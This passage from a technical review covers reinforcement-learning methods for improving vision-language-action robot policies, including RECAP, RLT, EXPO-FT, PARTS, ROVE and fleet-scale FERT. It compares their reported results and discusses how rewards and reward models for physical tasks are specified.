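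The labels then change how often the policy chooses each action. Suppose that, in one situation, 30% of the recorded grasps come from the left and 70% from the right. If 80% of the grasps from the left and 20% of those from the right have positive labels, then positive grasps from the left make up 24% of the data and positive grasps from the right make up 14%.

A policy conditioned on positive advantage will therefore grasp from the left about 63% of the time (24/38). A grasp that never appears in the data still has zero probability, as in the reweighting formula.

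### What RECAP achieved on laundry, boxes and espresso

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a fixed robot with two arms and three cameras. The robot had 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt or a pair of shorts, 500 seconds to fold a button-up shirt, 200 seconds to make a double espresso, and 600 seconds to fold a cardboard box, label it and stack it in a crate. The policy for the button-up shirt had trained on 11 types of laundry, of which the button-up shirt was among the hardest.

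RECAP more than doubled throughput and cut the failure rate by about half on the button-up shirt and espresso tasks, compared with the same model after supervised fine-tuning. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except the button-up shirt. On T-shirts and shorts, where the model already succeeded nearly every time, RECAP mainly made it faster.

The robot also made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours. These runs suggest that the policies can keep working beyond a short test, but the runs were demonstrations and not part of the measured comparisons.

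More rounds helped, though not always immediately. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts per round without human corrections, and throughput rose by 50% over two rounds. Box assembly used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions per round. Its success rate rose in both rounds, but its throughput fell after the first and then doubled in the second, so the robot must have become slower at first. An engineer who looked only at throughput might have abandoned the method after the first round.

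On T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with two other ways of learning from the same data. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage. It reached a reasonable success rate but produced slower policies. A version of PPO needed very small updates to stay stable and did not perform well. Neither method improved much on the supervised model. These results are good evidence that RECAP suits old, mixed data, but the comparison is a hard test for PPO, which normally learns from fresh attempts. AWR and PPO also started from a model pre-trained without advantage labels, so some of RECAP's lead may come from its pre-training.

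Amin and colleagues also tested whether RECAP could remove one specific mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up, from a starting position that often made the supervised policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues say that it learned this entirely from autonomous attempts, but the appendix to an earlier version of their paper lists 658 episodes with human corrections for the same test, so it is unclear whether RL alone removed the mistake. The test also used a single shirt in a fixed position, so it doesn't show that the robot would get the collar right on other shirts.

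RECAP needs human labels, corrections and resets. Its other main limit is its simple exploration, which relies on randomness in the policy and on human interventions to find better actions. This is enough when the starting policy already does roughly the right thing, but RECAP does not search systematically for very different ways of doing the task.

### A small learner attached to a large policy

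HIL-SERL, which Jianlan Luo, Charles Xu, Jeffrey Wu and Sergey Levine introduced in 2024, is one of the earlier systems that trained small policies from scratch on physical robots. A person corrected the robot as it practised, and within 1 to 2.5 hours the robot succeeded almost every time at tasks such as assembling a motherboard.

Xu and colleagues attached a small learner of this kind to a VLA in RLT, the method behind the Ethernet results described earlier. A small network called the actor adjusts the VLA's chunks and trains alongside a critic of similar size. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) explains that both networks are small enough to train hundreds of times per second on the robot itself.

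The VLA's internal representation of its input is too large for the small actor and critic networks, so Xu and colleagues trained an encoder to compress it into one short list of numbers, the RL token. They trained the encoder together with a decoder that reconstructed the original representation from the token alone, so that the token would keep as much of the information as possible. This training used only demonstrations of the task, and the encoder stayed frozen during RL.

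The actor receives the RL token, the robot's readings of its own position and the VLA's proposed chunk. It learns to minimise

−Q(situation, chunk) + β × (distance from the VLA's chunk)²,

where Q is the critic's estimate. For example, if moving the plug to the left adds 0.1 to the estimate per millimetre and β is 0.05, the best adjustment is 1 millimetre. Doubling β halves it. This term does much the same job as a KL penalty, keeping the robot close to sensible behaviour while the critic is still unreliable.

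The actor could simply copy the VLA's proposal. To prevent this, training replaces the proposal with zeros half the time, so the actor also has to learn to produce a good chunk by itself.

Xu and colleagues tested RLT on four tasks: driving a 3-millimetre screw with an electric screwdriver, fastening a zip tie, and inserting an Ethernet cable and a charger. They used RL only for the most delicate phase of each task. The robot practised each task for long enough to produce between 15 minutes and 5 hours of data. In the hardest case, success at driving the screw rose from 20% to 65%.

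The Ethernet and charger policies were already fairly reliable, and RL mainly made them faster. Physical Intelligence reports that the median Ethernet insertion took 66 steps after RL, or about 1.3 seconds, compared with 228 steps for the original VLA and 146 for human operators.

Each part of the design contributed to the Ethernet result. Throughput fell by half when Xu and colleagues replaced the RL token with features from a standard image-recognition network. Removing the penalty for deviating from the VLA reduced performance the most. When the actor didn't receive the VLA's proposal, it eventually performed just as well but failed more often during training.

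Xu and colleagues also compared RLT with DSRL, which keeps the VLA frozen and uses RL to choose the random noise from which the VLA generates an action. DSRL can therefore select only among actions the VLA could already produce. It matched RLT's success rate on the Ethernet task but was much slower. Imitating human corrections gave a similar result.

### Changing what the small learner controls

RLT leaves the VLA frozen and relies on a person to decide when the small network takes over. Three later methods change one or both of these choices.

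*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung et al., 2026) keeps training the VLA by imitation while a small network learns to edit its actions. At each decision, the VLA proposes several action chunks, the small network produces an edited version of each, and the robot executes whichever chunk the critic rates highest. An operator can take over at any time, and does so mostly early in training.

The eight test tasks included flipping a toy egg with a spatula, hanging string lights and potting a pool ball. After an average of 19 minutes of robot data, the policies succeeded in all 30 test attempts on every task. The supervised policies had averaged 20.5 out of 30. Imitating human corrections without RL averaged 22.1, and on the pool shot it reduced successes from 23 to 14. Thirty successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 88% on any one task, but 240 attempts without a failure across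 the eight tasks is a strong result.

*VLA-Precision* (Su, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses RL to change the VLA's own action expert, so the robot runs a single improved model and doesn't have to switch between policies. An inaccurate critic could damage skills the VLA already has, so early in training the action expert learns mainly from successful actions and human corrections. The critic gains influence as its estimates improve. To save computation, the system stores the frozen vision-language core's output for each recorded situation and reuses it. On nine precise chemistry tasks, the method averaged 98.3% success after about 46 minutes of training per task.

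Long tasks create a different problem, because a robot can do an early step perfectly and still earn no reward when a later step fails. Suppose it opens an earbud case 80% of the time, then seats the first earbud 40% of the time and the second 30%. Out of 100 full attempts, about 32 reach the second earbud and about 10 earn a reward, so about 22 of the 32 successful first insertions earn nothing.

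*From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes PARTS, which trains a separate small network for each difficult step and rewards it for that step alone. The frozen vision-language-action model (VLA) does everything else. People identify the difficult steps and define success for each. AI coding agents then write programs that switch the small networks on and off, judge the outcome and reset the scene where possible.

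On the task of moving a cable from one router to another, PARTS raised the success rate from 50% to 95% with 29 minutes of practice. With 17 minutes, it raised the share of LEGO bricks sorted before the deadline from 54% to 82% by correcting only how far the gripper closed. Su, Yang and colleagues report an average increase from 32% to 61% across the LEGO and earbud tasks, which implies that the rate of complete success with the earbuds rose from 10% to 40%.

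| Method | What RL trains | Human corrections in practice | Practice per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | The whole VLA | On most tasks | 600 to about 1,900 attempts |
| RLT | A small actor for one delicate phase | Optional | 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data |
| EXPO-FT | A small editor, while the VLA keeps imitating | Yes | 14 to 35 minutes of robot data |
| VLA-Precision | Part of the VLA's action expert | Yes | About 46 minutes on average |
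| PARTS | One small network per difficult step | No | Tens of minutes of robot data |

### When human corrections are worth copying

RECAP assumes that operators' corrections are always good enough to label positive. This is reasonable for simple arms with grippers, but *ROVE* (2026), a study from XPENG Robotics and three universities, found that the assumption can fail badly for a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. To take over, an operator wearing a headset and motion-capture equipment has to match the robot's current posture, often when the robot is already close to failure. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hands back or spend time adjusting before they make any progress.

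A policy trained to imitate these corrections also learned to hesitate, and it did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone, both at wiping a whiteboard and at putting bread in a toaster.

*ROVE* therefore divides each corrected attempt into the robot's own actions, the operator's period of adjustment and the recovery. A penalty of 500 in the reward at the end of the adjustment period makes everything before it count as leading to a failure, while the recovery is judged by how quickly it finishes the task. Like RECAP, the method then labels actions by their advantage.

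The value function is also trained to be optimistic. Suppose half the recorded attempts from some situation need 100 more steps and half need 300. An ordinary value function would predict the average, −200. If training gives outcomes above the prediction nine times the weight of those below it, the prediction becomes −120, which is closer to what a good recovery can achieve. Clumsy corrections then fall further short of the prediction. The value function also learns about recovery from videos of people doing the tasks with their own hands, although the policy can't directly copy the actions in them.

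Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task. *ROVE* did better on average than RECAP, but the two methods differ in their value functions as well as in how they label corrections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of always labelling corrections positive. An engineer should check how good the corrections are before training a policy to copy them, particularly if the robot is hard to control.

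### What practice on hardware costs

Reports of learning in minutes usually leave out the kind of overhead described earlier for the Ethernet task, where practice took about eight times as long as the robot data it produced. At the same ratio, the average EXPO-FT task would take about two and a half hours. Box assembly is a longer task, and if every attempt used its full ten minutes, one round of RECAP would occupy a robot for 160 hours, or three robots for more than two days each.

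Resets are especially awkward for insertion tasks, because the part has to come out again after every success. Su, Yang and colleagues automated resets for LEGO bricks, which the robot could put back on the table. But the robot couldn't pull a seated earbud out of its case or retrieve one from the floor, so a person had to do it.

Judging outcomes also takes a person's time, unless software can do it. Dong and colleagues wrote a rule-based success detector for each task, and the detectors were more than 95% accurate. PARTS used automatic judgments for bricks and cables, but a person checked the earbud labels because a seated earbud looks much like one resting on the case.

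Automating resets can leave a robot practising from too narrow a range of starting positions. In PARTS, the robot practised inserting earbuds from nearly the same position each time, and its corrections could then fail when the VLA delivered the case at a slightly different angle. Su, Yang and colleagues periodically trained fresh networks on all the successful attempts and a sample of the failures to address this. For the screw and zip-tie tasks, Xu and colleagues instead had the robot practise the delicate phase alone at first, then the whole task.

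The risk of damage limits how freely a robot can explore. Most of these methods therefore allow only small changes to the VLA's actions, and PARTS also restricts them to certain directions, such as opening and closing the gripper. These limits make practice safer and faster, but they can also rule out better ways to do the task. A robot trained with RLT learned to wiggle an Ethernet plug into place because that was a small change to what the VLA already did. None of these methods would be likely to teach the robot to hold the plug in its other hand.

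Large models also take time to respond. π\*0.6 needs 100 to 150 milliseconds to compute a chunk, which is acceptable for folding a shirt but slow for catching a moving object. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) extends EXPO-FT to reduce this delay in fast-changing tasks.

### How far the results carry over

These trials provide strong evidence that RL can improve a particular robot's performance on a particular task. Each team compared policies on the same hardware, and many of the gains are too large to be due to chance.

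The trials provide much less evidence of how the policies would perform in other settings. Amin and colleagues trained and tested each policy in the same setting, and the other teams mostly did the same. A policy that has practised on one port for two hours may have adapted to that port's rough edge or to the exact position of one camera. Where the number is given, RECAP's experiments used only three or four robots per task, too few to show how much results vary across many robots.

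The teams' own staff also judged most of the results. This matters little for pocketing a pool ball, but more for folding a shirt, where success is a matter of judgment. Someone who knows which policy is running may be more generous to the new one in borderline cases. Outsiders could rule this out with little effort by scoring videos without knowing which policy they show.

Results can change a lot when another team runs a method. Dong and colleagues varied the starting positions more than the original trials did, and HIL-SERL averaged 5.5 successes out of 30 across four tasks. After more training, it picked up a cube in 27 of 30 attempts. Xu and colleagues ran HIL-SERL at 50 actions per second instead of the original 10, without its usual limits on where the arm could move, and it failed on the Ethernet task.

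EXPO-FT fared similarly when Su, Yang and colleagues ran it on their long tasks without human corrections. The resulting policy was worse than the one it started from, and sometimes lost the ability to unplug a cable. RLT and DSRL barely improved on the starting policy. All the methods had the same amount of robot time, but PARTS could use all of it on steps that people had identified as difficult, and it received a reward for each step. The other methods mostly had to learn from one score at the end of the task. The comparison therefore supports breaking up long tasks, but it doesn't show that EXPO-FT works poorly on short tasks where an operator can step in.

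An engineer choosing between these methods should probably give more weight to how closely a trial resembles the intended job than to its reported success rate. Trials on more robots would also help. A later study with 96 robots used both RECAP and RLT as baselines.

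## Robot fleets that learn while they work

Sixteen robots that practise for four hours produce 64 hours of experience, which would take one robot eight working days. This data comes from many machines and many versions of the policy, so a method that works on one robot may not work on a fleet.

### What changes when robots share a policy

If one phone box in a thousand has a stiff lid, a robot that packs 100 boxes a day will encounter one every ten days on average, while a fleet of 96 such robots will encounter about ten a day. The fleet can therefore learn to handle problems that a single robot would rarely see.

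Robots of the same model also differ slightly in their calibration and hardware. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, shows that a policy trained on one robot can fail on others. The team trained policies on human corrections from a single robot, then tested them on two others. On a task that involves plugging in a phone charger, success fell from 15.8% before this training to 0.8%. On assembling a stool, it fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. With corrections from four robots, success rose to 59.2% on the charging task and 80.0% on the stool. The single robot also supplied less data, from fewer people, so differences between robots may not be the only cause. On two less exacting tasks, folding a T-shirt and arranging flowers, corrections from one robot were enough to improve the policy.

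A fleet's data also comes from several policy versions at once. Robots finish their attempts at different times, and the same team calculated that its 96 robots would have completed only a third as many attempts if they had all waited for the slowest before each update. Robots in a fleet therefore keep working and pick up new versions as they become available. The resulting mix of data suits off-policy methods and imitation better than PPO. Even a value function can become outdated as the policy changes. *Value as Memory* (2026) raises this objection to RECAP, and its own method updates the value function continually.

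The other constraint is human supervision. According to *Physical AI*, early fleets mostly practised grasping, because a robot can detect without help whether it is holding something. A later system, Sirius-Fleet, predicts when a robot is about to fail and alerts a person to step in. *SOP* (2026) streams attempts and corrections from a fleet to a central learner, which can use either RECAP or HG-DAgger, a method that imitates human corrections. SOP's performance rose almost in proportion to the number of robots.

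### One critic for eight tasks

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a sparse reward and a fleet of 16 two-armed robots to train a single policy, based on π0.5, for eight tasks. Four were grocery jobs, such as restocking a freezer and correcting misplaced items. The other four were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, which took three to five minutes each.

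Training began with 652 hours of recorded data. About half consisted of demonstrations, and the rest was earlier robot attempts and "play" data, in which a person deliberately explored ways to fail. The fleet then practised for four hours, adding about 60 robot-hours. Operators could take over when a robot needed help.

As usual, the critic's target for each chunk is the reward plus an estimate of what the next situation is worth. Like the value function in *ROVE*, this estimate is deliberately optimistic, because the data contains so many bad attempts. To produce it, a second network predicts the whole distribution of scores that the critic gives to the chunks recorded in a situation, and the target uses a high quantile of that distribution:

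target = reward + γᴴ × (τ-quantile of the scores in the next situation),

where H is the number of actions in a chunk, here 30.

Suppose a robot is holding a teapot over a cup, and 70% of the recorded chunks from there score 0.2 while 30% score 0.9. The average is 0.41, but the quantile at τ = 0.8 is 0.9. The critic's estimate therefore reflects how well the robot poured in its better attempts. It doesn't depend on scores for untried actions, which are the critic's least reliable.

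A high quantile can still be too optimistic when the predicted scores are widely spread. The method therefore lowers τ as the spread increases:

τ = τ₀ − 0.3 × (entropy of the distribution, scaled from 0 to 1),

within fixed limits. The starting value τ₀ is 0.6 for the recorded data and 0.9 during practice.

On the long tasks, this method reached a final score of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for a standard method that estimates a single number. Adjusting τ may matter more than using a distribution, although the distribution supplies the measure of uncertainty. After training on recorded data alone, the average score over all eight tasks was 0.84 with either the standard method or the distribution with a constant τ, and 0.88 when τ could vary.

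### From the critic's gradient to the policy

The critic can indicate how to improve a chunk, for instance by moving the teapot slightly to the left. Using that information to train a flow-matching policy is difficult because the policy builds each chunk in several steps. Calculating each network parameter's effect through all of those steps takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable.

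Wang and colleagues use a method called Q-learning with adjoint matching. It aims for

new probability of a chunk ∝ reference probability × exp(critic's score/λ),

which is the reweighting formula from the theory section, applied to one decision at a time. The reference is a frozen copy of the policy from before RL. Each update has four steps:

1. The reference policy turns random noise into a chunk, and the software saves every intermediate point.
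2. The critic's gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the finished chunk would raise its score most.
3. The algorithm carries this gradient back along the saved path to work out how each intermediate step should change.
4. The new policy learns to make those changes by ordinary regression, much as it learned to imitate demonstrations.

With the reported setting of λ = 2, if one chunk scores 0.2 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by only about 10%. But a four-minute job takes 240 chunks, so small changes can have a large combined effect.

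The table gives average scores for the resulting policy and the methods that Wang and colleagues compared it with.

| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP, two rounds | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| New method, recorded data only | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| New method, after fleet practice | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

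The overall figure of 95% is only partly a success rate. It counts complete successes for the grocery tasks, but for the long tasks it averages scores for individual steps, with half a point for a step that needed a retry or had a minor flaw. On a seven-step job, an average of 0.91 could mean that anywhere from 37% to 100% of attempts completed every step.

The comparison with RECAP is also flawed because RECAP didn't train on the 316 hours of earlier attempts and play data that the new method used, although it had twice as many new robot-hours. Some of the difference may come from that data. The improvement from 0.79 to 0.91 on the long tasks is better evidence that fleet practice helps, since both scores come from the same method, before and after the practice.

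### Using failures to choose which successes to imitate

*Learning from Fleet Experience* introduces a different approach, Collective Experience Learning. Its algorithm, failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning (FERT), trains a policy based on π0 to imitate only the fleet's successful attempts, and uses the failures to determine which parts of those attempts to train on most. The algorithm has no critic or value function.

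Suppose a robot packing a phone knocks the lid off the box. An operator marks the attempt as a failure, and the algorithm then does the following:

1. It takes up to three seconds of the attempt, ending a third of a second before the recording stops. This leaves out the last frames, which may show only the aftermath.
2. It describes each frame by its image features and the positions of the robot's joints.
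3. It searches every stored success for the stretch that matches best. The frames must match in order, but the successful robot may have moved at up to half the speed.
4. It selects the ten successes with the closest matches and adds a second of movement before and after each matching stretch.
5. It makes training sample those stretches more often.

In the last step, every stored chunk has a priority, and training samples chunks in proportion to their priorities. After each failure that finds a match, the update is

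new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the chunk inside a selected stretch.

A new chunk starts with a priority of 0.5. This rises to 1.44 if the chunk lies wholly inside a selected stretch, and falls to 0.44 if the chunk is unselected. The policy therefore practises successful lid placements about three times as often as other new chunks, until different failures become more common.

There is a mathematical reason why imitating successes can work at all. If J is the probability of success, its gradient is

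∇J = J × (average over successful attempts of the sum of ∇log π(action)),

where π is the policy's probability of each action. Imitating the current policy's own successes therefore changes the policy in the direction that raises its success rate fastest. In a fleet this is only approximately true, because some of the stored successes come from older versions.

The paper also analyses a simplified job in which every stage must succeed. In that job, the benefit of practising a stage grows with the square of its failure rate, so practising a stage that fails 20% of the time helps 100 times as much as practising one that fails 2% of the time, provided the retrieval finds the weak stages.

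### Results with up to 96 robots

The team first trained each policy on demonstrations and human corrections. During FERT, people only reset the scene and labelled each attempt as a success or failure. The team then ran 120 trials per task, split between two robots that had collected no training data.

| Task | Before FERT | After FERT | Robots | RLT | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
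| Fold a T-shirt | 85.8% | 98.3% | 16 | 88.3% | 91.7% |
| Charge a phone | 60.0% | 97.5% | 16 | 75.8% | 82.5% |
| Assemble a stool | 81.7% | 93.3% | 32 | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Package a phone | 79.2% | 98.3% | 96 | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| **Average** | **81.0%** | **97.3%** | | **85.0%** | **85.8%** |

FERT cut the average failure rate from 19% to under 3%. The policies also beat people operating the robots remotely, who succeeded in about 81% of attempts on average. The operators' skill varied widely, with one packaging the phone correctly in 5 of 20 attempts and two others in 19 of 20.

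The 96-robot run lasted one working day and produced 9,834 attempts. On average, one of the robots broke down every 22 minutes, but the others kept working, and faults cost only 1.3% of the fleet's time. If the whole system had needed a ten-minute restart after every fault, it would have lost about a quarter of its attempts.

Small fleets often did worse than no further training at all. On phone packaging, where the starting policy succeeded 79.2% of the time, the results were:

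| Robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success after FERT | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

With eight robots, success on the stool also fell, from 81.7% to 75.0%. The team suggests that small fleets collect too few kinds of success to match the failures. The last gain in success, from 64 to 96 robots, could be chance, but the overall trend is clear. However, each robot practised for the same length of time, so 96 robots collected about six times as much data as 16, and the trend could be due to the extra data rather than the extra robots. Running 16 robots for six times as long would show whether the variety of machines matters when the amount of data is the same.

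Human corrections didn't scale as well. HG-DAgger's success rate on the stool fell from 80.0% with eight robots to 63.3% with 16, possibly because operators couldn't watch so many robots closely enough to correct them well.

The retrieval step was essential. With 16 robots on phone packaging, success was 86.7% with retrieval and 64.2% when training sampled all the successes equally, which was worse than before training. Success also fell to 57.5% without the extra second of movement on each side, and to 75.0% when the robots received new policies five times as often. An engineer who copied the method with slightly different settings might see no improvement.

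### Does a fleet need a value function?

FERT beat both RECAP and RLT on every task without learning a value function, though this comparison on real robots was very uneven. The result seems to contradict the simulated results of Korniak and colleagues, in which methods with a critic did much better than imitating successes, especially on unpractised tasks.

The team ran RECAP for one round, although the method is designed for several. On phone packaging, RECAP had 458 new attempts, while FERT had 9,834. RLT learned on one robot from about 40 complete attempts, and the team then tested it on two different robots. People corrected the robots during practice with RECAP and RLT, but not with FERT. RECAP also reused 978 successful attempts with corrections from the earlier stage.

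Smaller fleets allow a fairer comparison. The 96 robots averaged 102 attempts each, so four robots would have made about 410, close to RECAP's 458. With four robots, FERT reached 50.8%, well below RECAP's 75.0%. With 16 robots and roughly 1,600 attempts, it reached 86.7%, only about level with RLT's 85.0%. FERT's clear lead on this task therefore depended on having much more data. That is still a reasonable argument for FERT, since a method that needs no corrections can collect more data for the same human effort, but it isn't evidence that value functions are unhelpful.

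Plain imitation failed in the retrieval test, which agrees with Korniak and colleagues. A fleet's successes contain many ordinary actions and a few that matter, and the training method has to pick out the important ones. RECAP does this with a value function, and FERT does it by resemblance to recent failures. Resemblance is simpler, but it can't distinguish a clumsy success from a skilful one, and nothing in FERT rewards speed. The critic-based policy of Wang and colleagues finished the long tasks about 24 seconds faster than the policy trained only on demonstrations.

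It is still unknown whether critics help real robots with tasks they haven't practised, which was the main advantage of critics in simulation. Neither fleet experiment tested this. FERT trained a separate policy for each task, and Wang and colleagues tested their shared policy only on the eight tasks it had practised.

The two critic-based studies also report findings about distributions that seem to conflict but could both be right. Korniak and colleagues found that critics that predict a distribution scaled poorly to several tasks, perhaps because returns vary so much between tasks. Wang and colleagues had good results across eight tasks with a critic that predicts a single number, as the best critic in the simulated study does. In their method, only a second network, which estimates the value of the next situation, predicts a distribution.

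Both approaches can also fail to help. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of robotic chess, neither imitating successes nor any of three variants of RECAP improved on ordinary imitation by more than the noise in the tests. A large value function had memorised its training attempts, which made its labels useless. The researchers switched to a smaller one and trained it only briefly, but RECAP still brought no clear gain.

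Researchers could settle the question by giving FERT and a critic-based method the same starting policy and the same 9,834 attempts, then testing both on practised and unpractised tasks. Until then, FERT looks like a good choice when a large fleet works on one task, while a critic seems more promising when data is scarce, speed matters or many tasks share a policy.

### Robots in customers' hands

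Both fleets belonged to research projects, although the papers describe their robots as deployed. AgiBot supplied the robots for both and had staff on both teams. The 96 robots worked at one site, where operators labelled every attempt, reset every scene and stopped the whole fleet for lunch. Warehouses and households are unlikely to label attempts and reset scenes for their robots.

Some robots with VLAs do work for paying customers, but the published results come mainly from policies trained by imitation. In *The Physical Intelligence Layer*, Physical Intelligence (2026) presents accounts by two companies that use its models. Weave's robots fold laundry at a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. Ultra reports a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, people would have controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour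 shift.

These robots learn from their work in a sense. Adding Weave's data to pre-training halved the number of human interventions per load of laundry, and Ultra uses its interventions as data for later models. But the models in the published comparisons had only supervised fine-tuning, so the figures don't measure the effect of RL. Nomagic, which makes warehouse robots, says it runs a VLA in live operation for a paying customer to handle selected unusual cases.

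Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* comes closer to commercial RL. The company trained two-armed humanoid robots with PPO on real hardware, using tasks from its industrial work. After days of practice, success at handing items to a person rose from 80% to 98%, and success at lifting a tote rose from 78% to 99%. Throughput rose by 85% on the first task and more than doubled on the second. The company reported these figures itself, and it describes RL at customers' sites as a plan. Its target is 99.9% success. At that rate, a robot that repeats a task 2,000 times a day would fail about twice a day, compared with 20 times at 99%.

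Humanoid also found that changes in a workplace can make training look effective when it isn't. In one run, the reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but it rose just as much for the original policy, which had no further training. The company discovered this because it runs the original policy in about 10% of attempts and compares it with the trained policy over the same period. Without this comparison, a customer could credit training for a gain that came from an easier batch of parts.

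As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a before-and-after measurement of RL on robots that customers are using. Such a study would have to show who judges the attempts when no researcher is present, and what happens when an exploring robot breaks something. Humanoid's robots stop and back away when the force at the wrist gets too high, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly account for safety.

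## How rewards for physical tasks are specified, and how well reward models score

A robot that keeps learning at a customer's site needs a reward for every attempt, and no researcher will be there to supply it. Producing that reward automatically is hard, even for tasks where any adult could see at a glance whether the robot succeeded.

### What a reward for folding a shirt has to cover

A robot has no sensor that detects whether a shirt is folded, so someone has to decide which camera images count as success. Amin and colleagues counted an orange T-shirt as folded only if its collar was centred and faced up. Two judges could still disagree about a collar that is a centimetre off centre, and a hooded top would need a different rule.

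A laundry would also care how neat the fold is, how long it takes and whether the robot damages the shirt. An engineer might combine these as

reward = 10 if folded + up to 2 for neatness − 0.01 per second − c if torn.

The weights in the reward determine what the robot learns. Suppose the reward is 10 for a folded shirt, minus 0.01 for each second taken and minus c for a tear. One policy folds a shirt in 60 seconds but tears one in 200. Another folds just as neatly in 90 seconds and tears none. The faster policy gains 0.3 per shirt by saving time and loses an average of c/200 through tears, so RL will favour it unless c is above 60, six times the reward for a folded shirt. A plain success label in effect sets c to zero, because a torn shirt can still be perfectly folded.

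Video doesn't always show that a robot is about to cause damage. A gripper that pulls too hard on a seam, for example, looks normal until the seam gives way. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ROBOMETER* that their video-based reward model has no access to contact forces and no output that predicts unsafe states. Engineers can add a separate penalty based on force-sensor readings, but they still have to choose the force limit.

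### Rules, labels and comparisons

The traditional reward is a hand-written formula. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, give the example of putting a bowl on a plate, where the formula combines the remaining distance with a check that the bowl is on the plate and the gripper is open. In a simulator, software can read these facts directly. On a real robot, engineers have to estimate them, sometimes crudely. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, mention success checks that track coloured pixels in part of the camera image. A similar rule for folding shirts might reward the robot for reducing the area of table the shirt covers, but crumpling the shirt would also reduce it. The shaping theorem shows how to add such a term without changing which policy is best, provided the success check is right.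 Engineers also have to write and debug a new formula for every task.

People can label success without writing a formula, but this takes time. At ten seconds per label, one person would need about 27 hours to label the 9,834 attempts that the 96-robot fleet made in one working day. Labellers may also disagree about borderline cases. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *HELP* that a label for the final result can't distinguish an efficient attempt from one that succeeded by trial and error.

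A success classifier learns to predict these labels from images or video. *RoboJev* (2026) describes an open model of this kind and reports how well it detects success, but not whether a policy can learn from it. A classifier tends to miss kinds of failure that its training examples don't cover. False positives matter most when the policy is weak. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 10% of failures. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, 100 rollouts will produce about 4.5 deserved rewards and 9.5 undeserved ones. If it succeeds half the time, they will produce 45 and 5. One remedy is a stricter threshold, which reduces false positives but misses more real successes. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) gives a reward only when Robometer, developed by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, estimates the probability of success at 0.85 or higher.

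Neatness is easier to compare than to grade. In preference learning, people choose the better of two attempts, and a model learns a score for each attempt such that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. People can judge separate qualities, such as neatness and gentleness, this way. But each comparison gives little information, so the method needs many. The scores are also unreliable for behaviour unlike any that people compared.

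Labels for a steps-to-completion estimate take almost no extra work to produce, because the timestamps in a successful recording show how long the robot still needed at each moment. RECAP's value function predicts the remaining time in steps, with a penalty for failure, and a newer model, RynnValue, predicts it in seconds. Such an estimate can reflect the operator's speed as well as the robot's progress. The same half-folded shirt may be 20 seconds from completion in a fast operator's recording and 60 seconds in a slow operator's.

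### Reward code written by language models

A language model can also write the reward function. In Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024, a language model wrote several reward functions as code, the system trained a policy in simulation with each, and the language model revised the code based on the results. Text2Reward and Language to Rewards also used language models to turn task descriptions into rewards.

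This saves engineers time but uses a lot of computation, since testing each reward means training a policy. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues note that most of these systems also rely on exact information from the simulator. Code can easily check the height of a simulated cube, but a real robot has no variable that records whether a collar is centred.

Later systems combine code with visual judgement. CoRe starts from a coded reward and adds a correction learned from a vision-language model's preferences. In PARTS, coding agents write success checks for real robots.

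### Asking a vision-language model to judge

A general-purpose vision-language model can judge a video without new code or training, but it may report events that never happened. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) shows examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained to reason about robots. The model gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which a drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot opened it. When the researchers asked it to describe the failed attempt, it described the gripper closing around the handle and dragging the box.

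*D&A* (2026) attributes errors of this kind partly to an implicit assumption that the attempt succeeded. Its method prompts the model to describe what complete success would look like before scoring the video. With this change alone, the model matched or beat reward models trained on robot data.

Gumbsch and colleagues improve the prompt automatically, using three to ten demonstrations. Their method, Demo2Reward, cuts each demonstration off at every frame, which produces many unfinished attempts as well as finished ones. A vision-language model judges these clips, and another rewrites the instruction in response to the mistakes. The method keeps a new instruction if it raises

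(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted).

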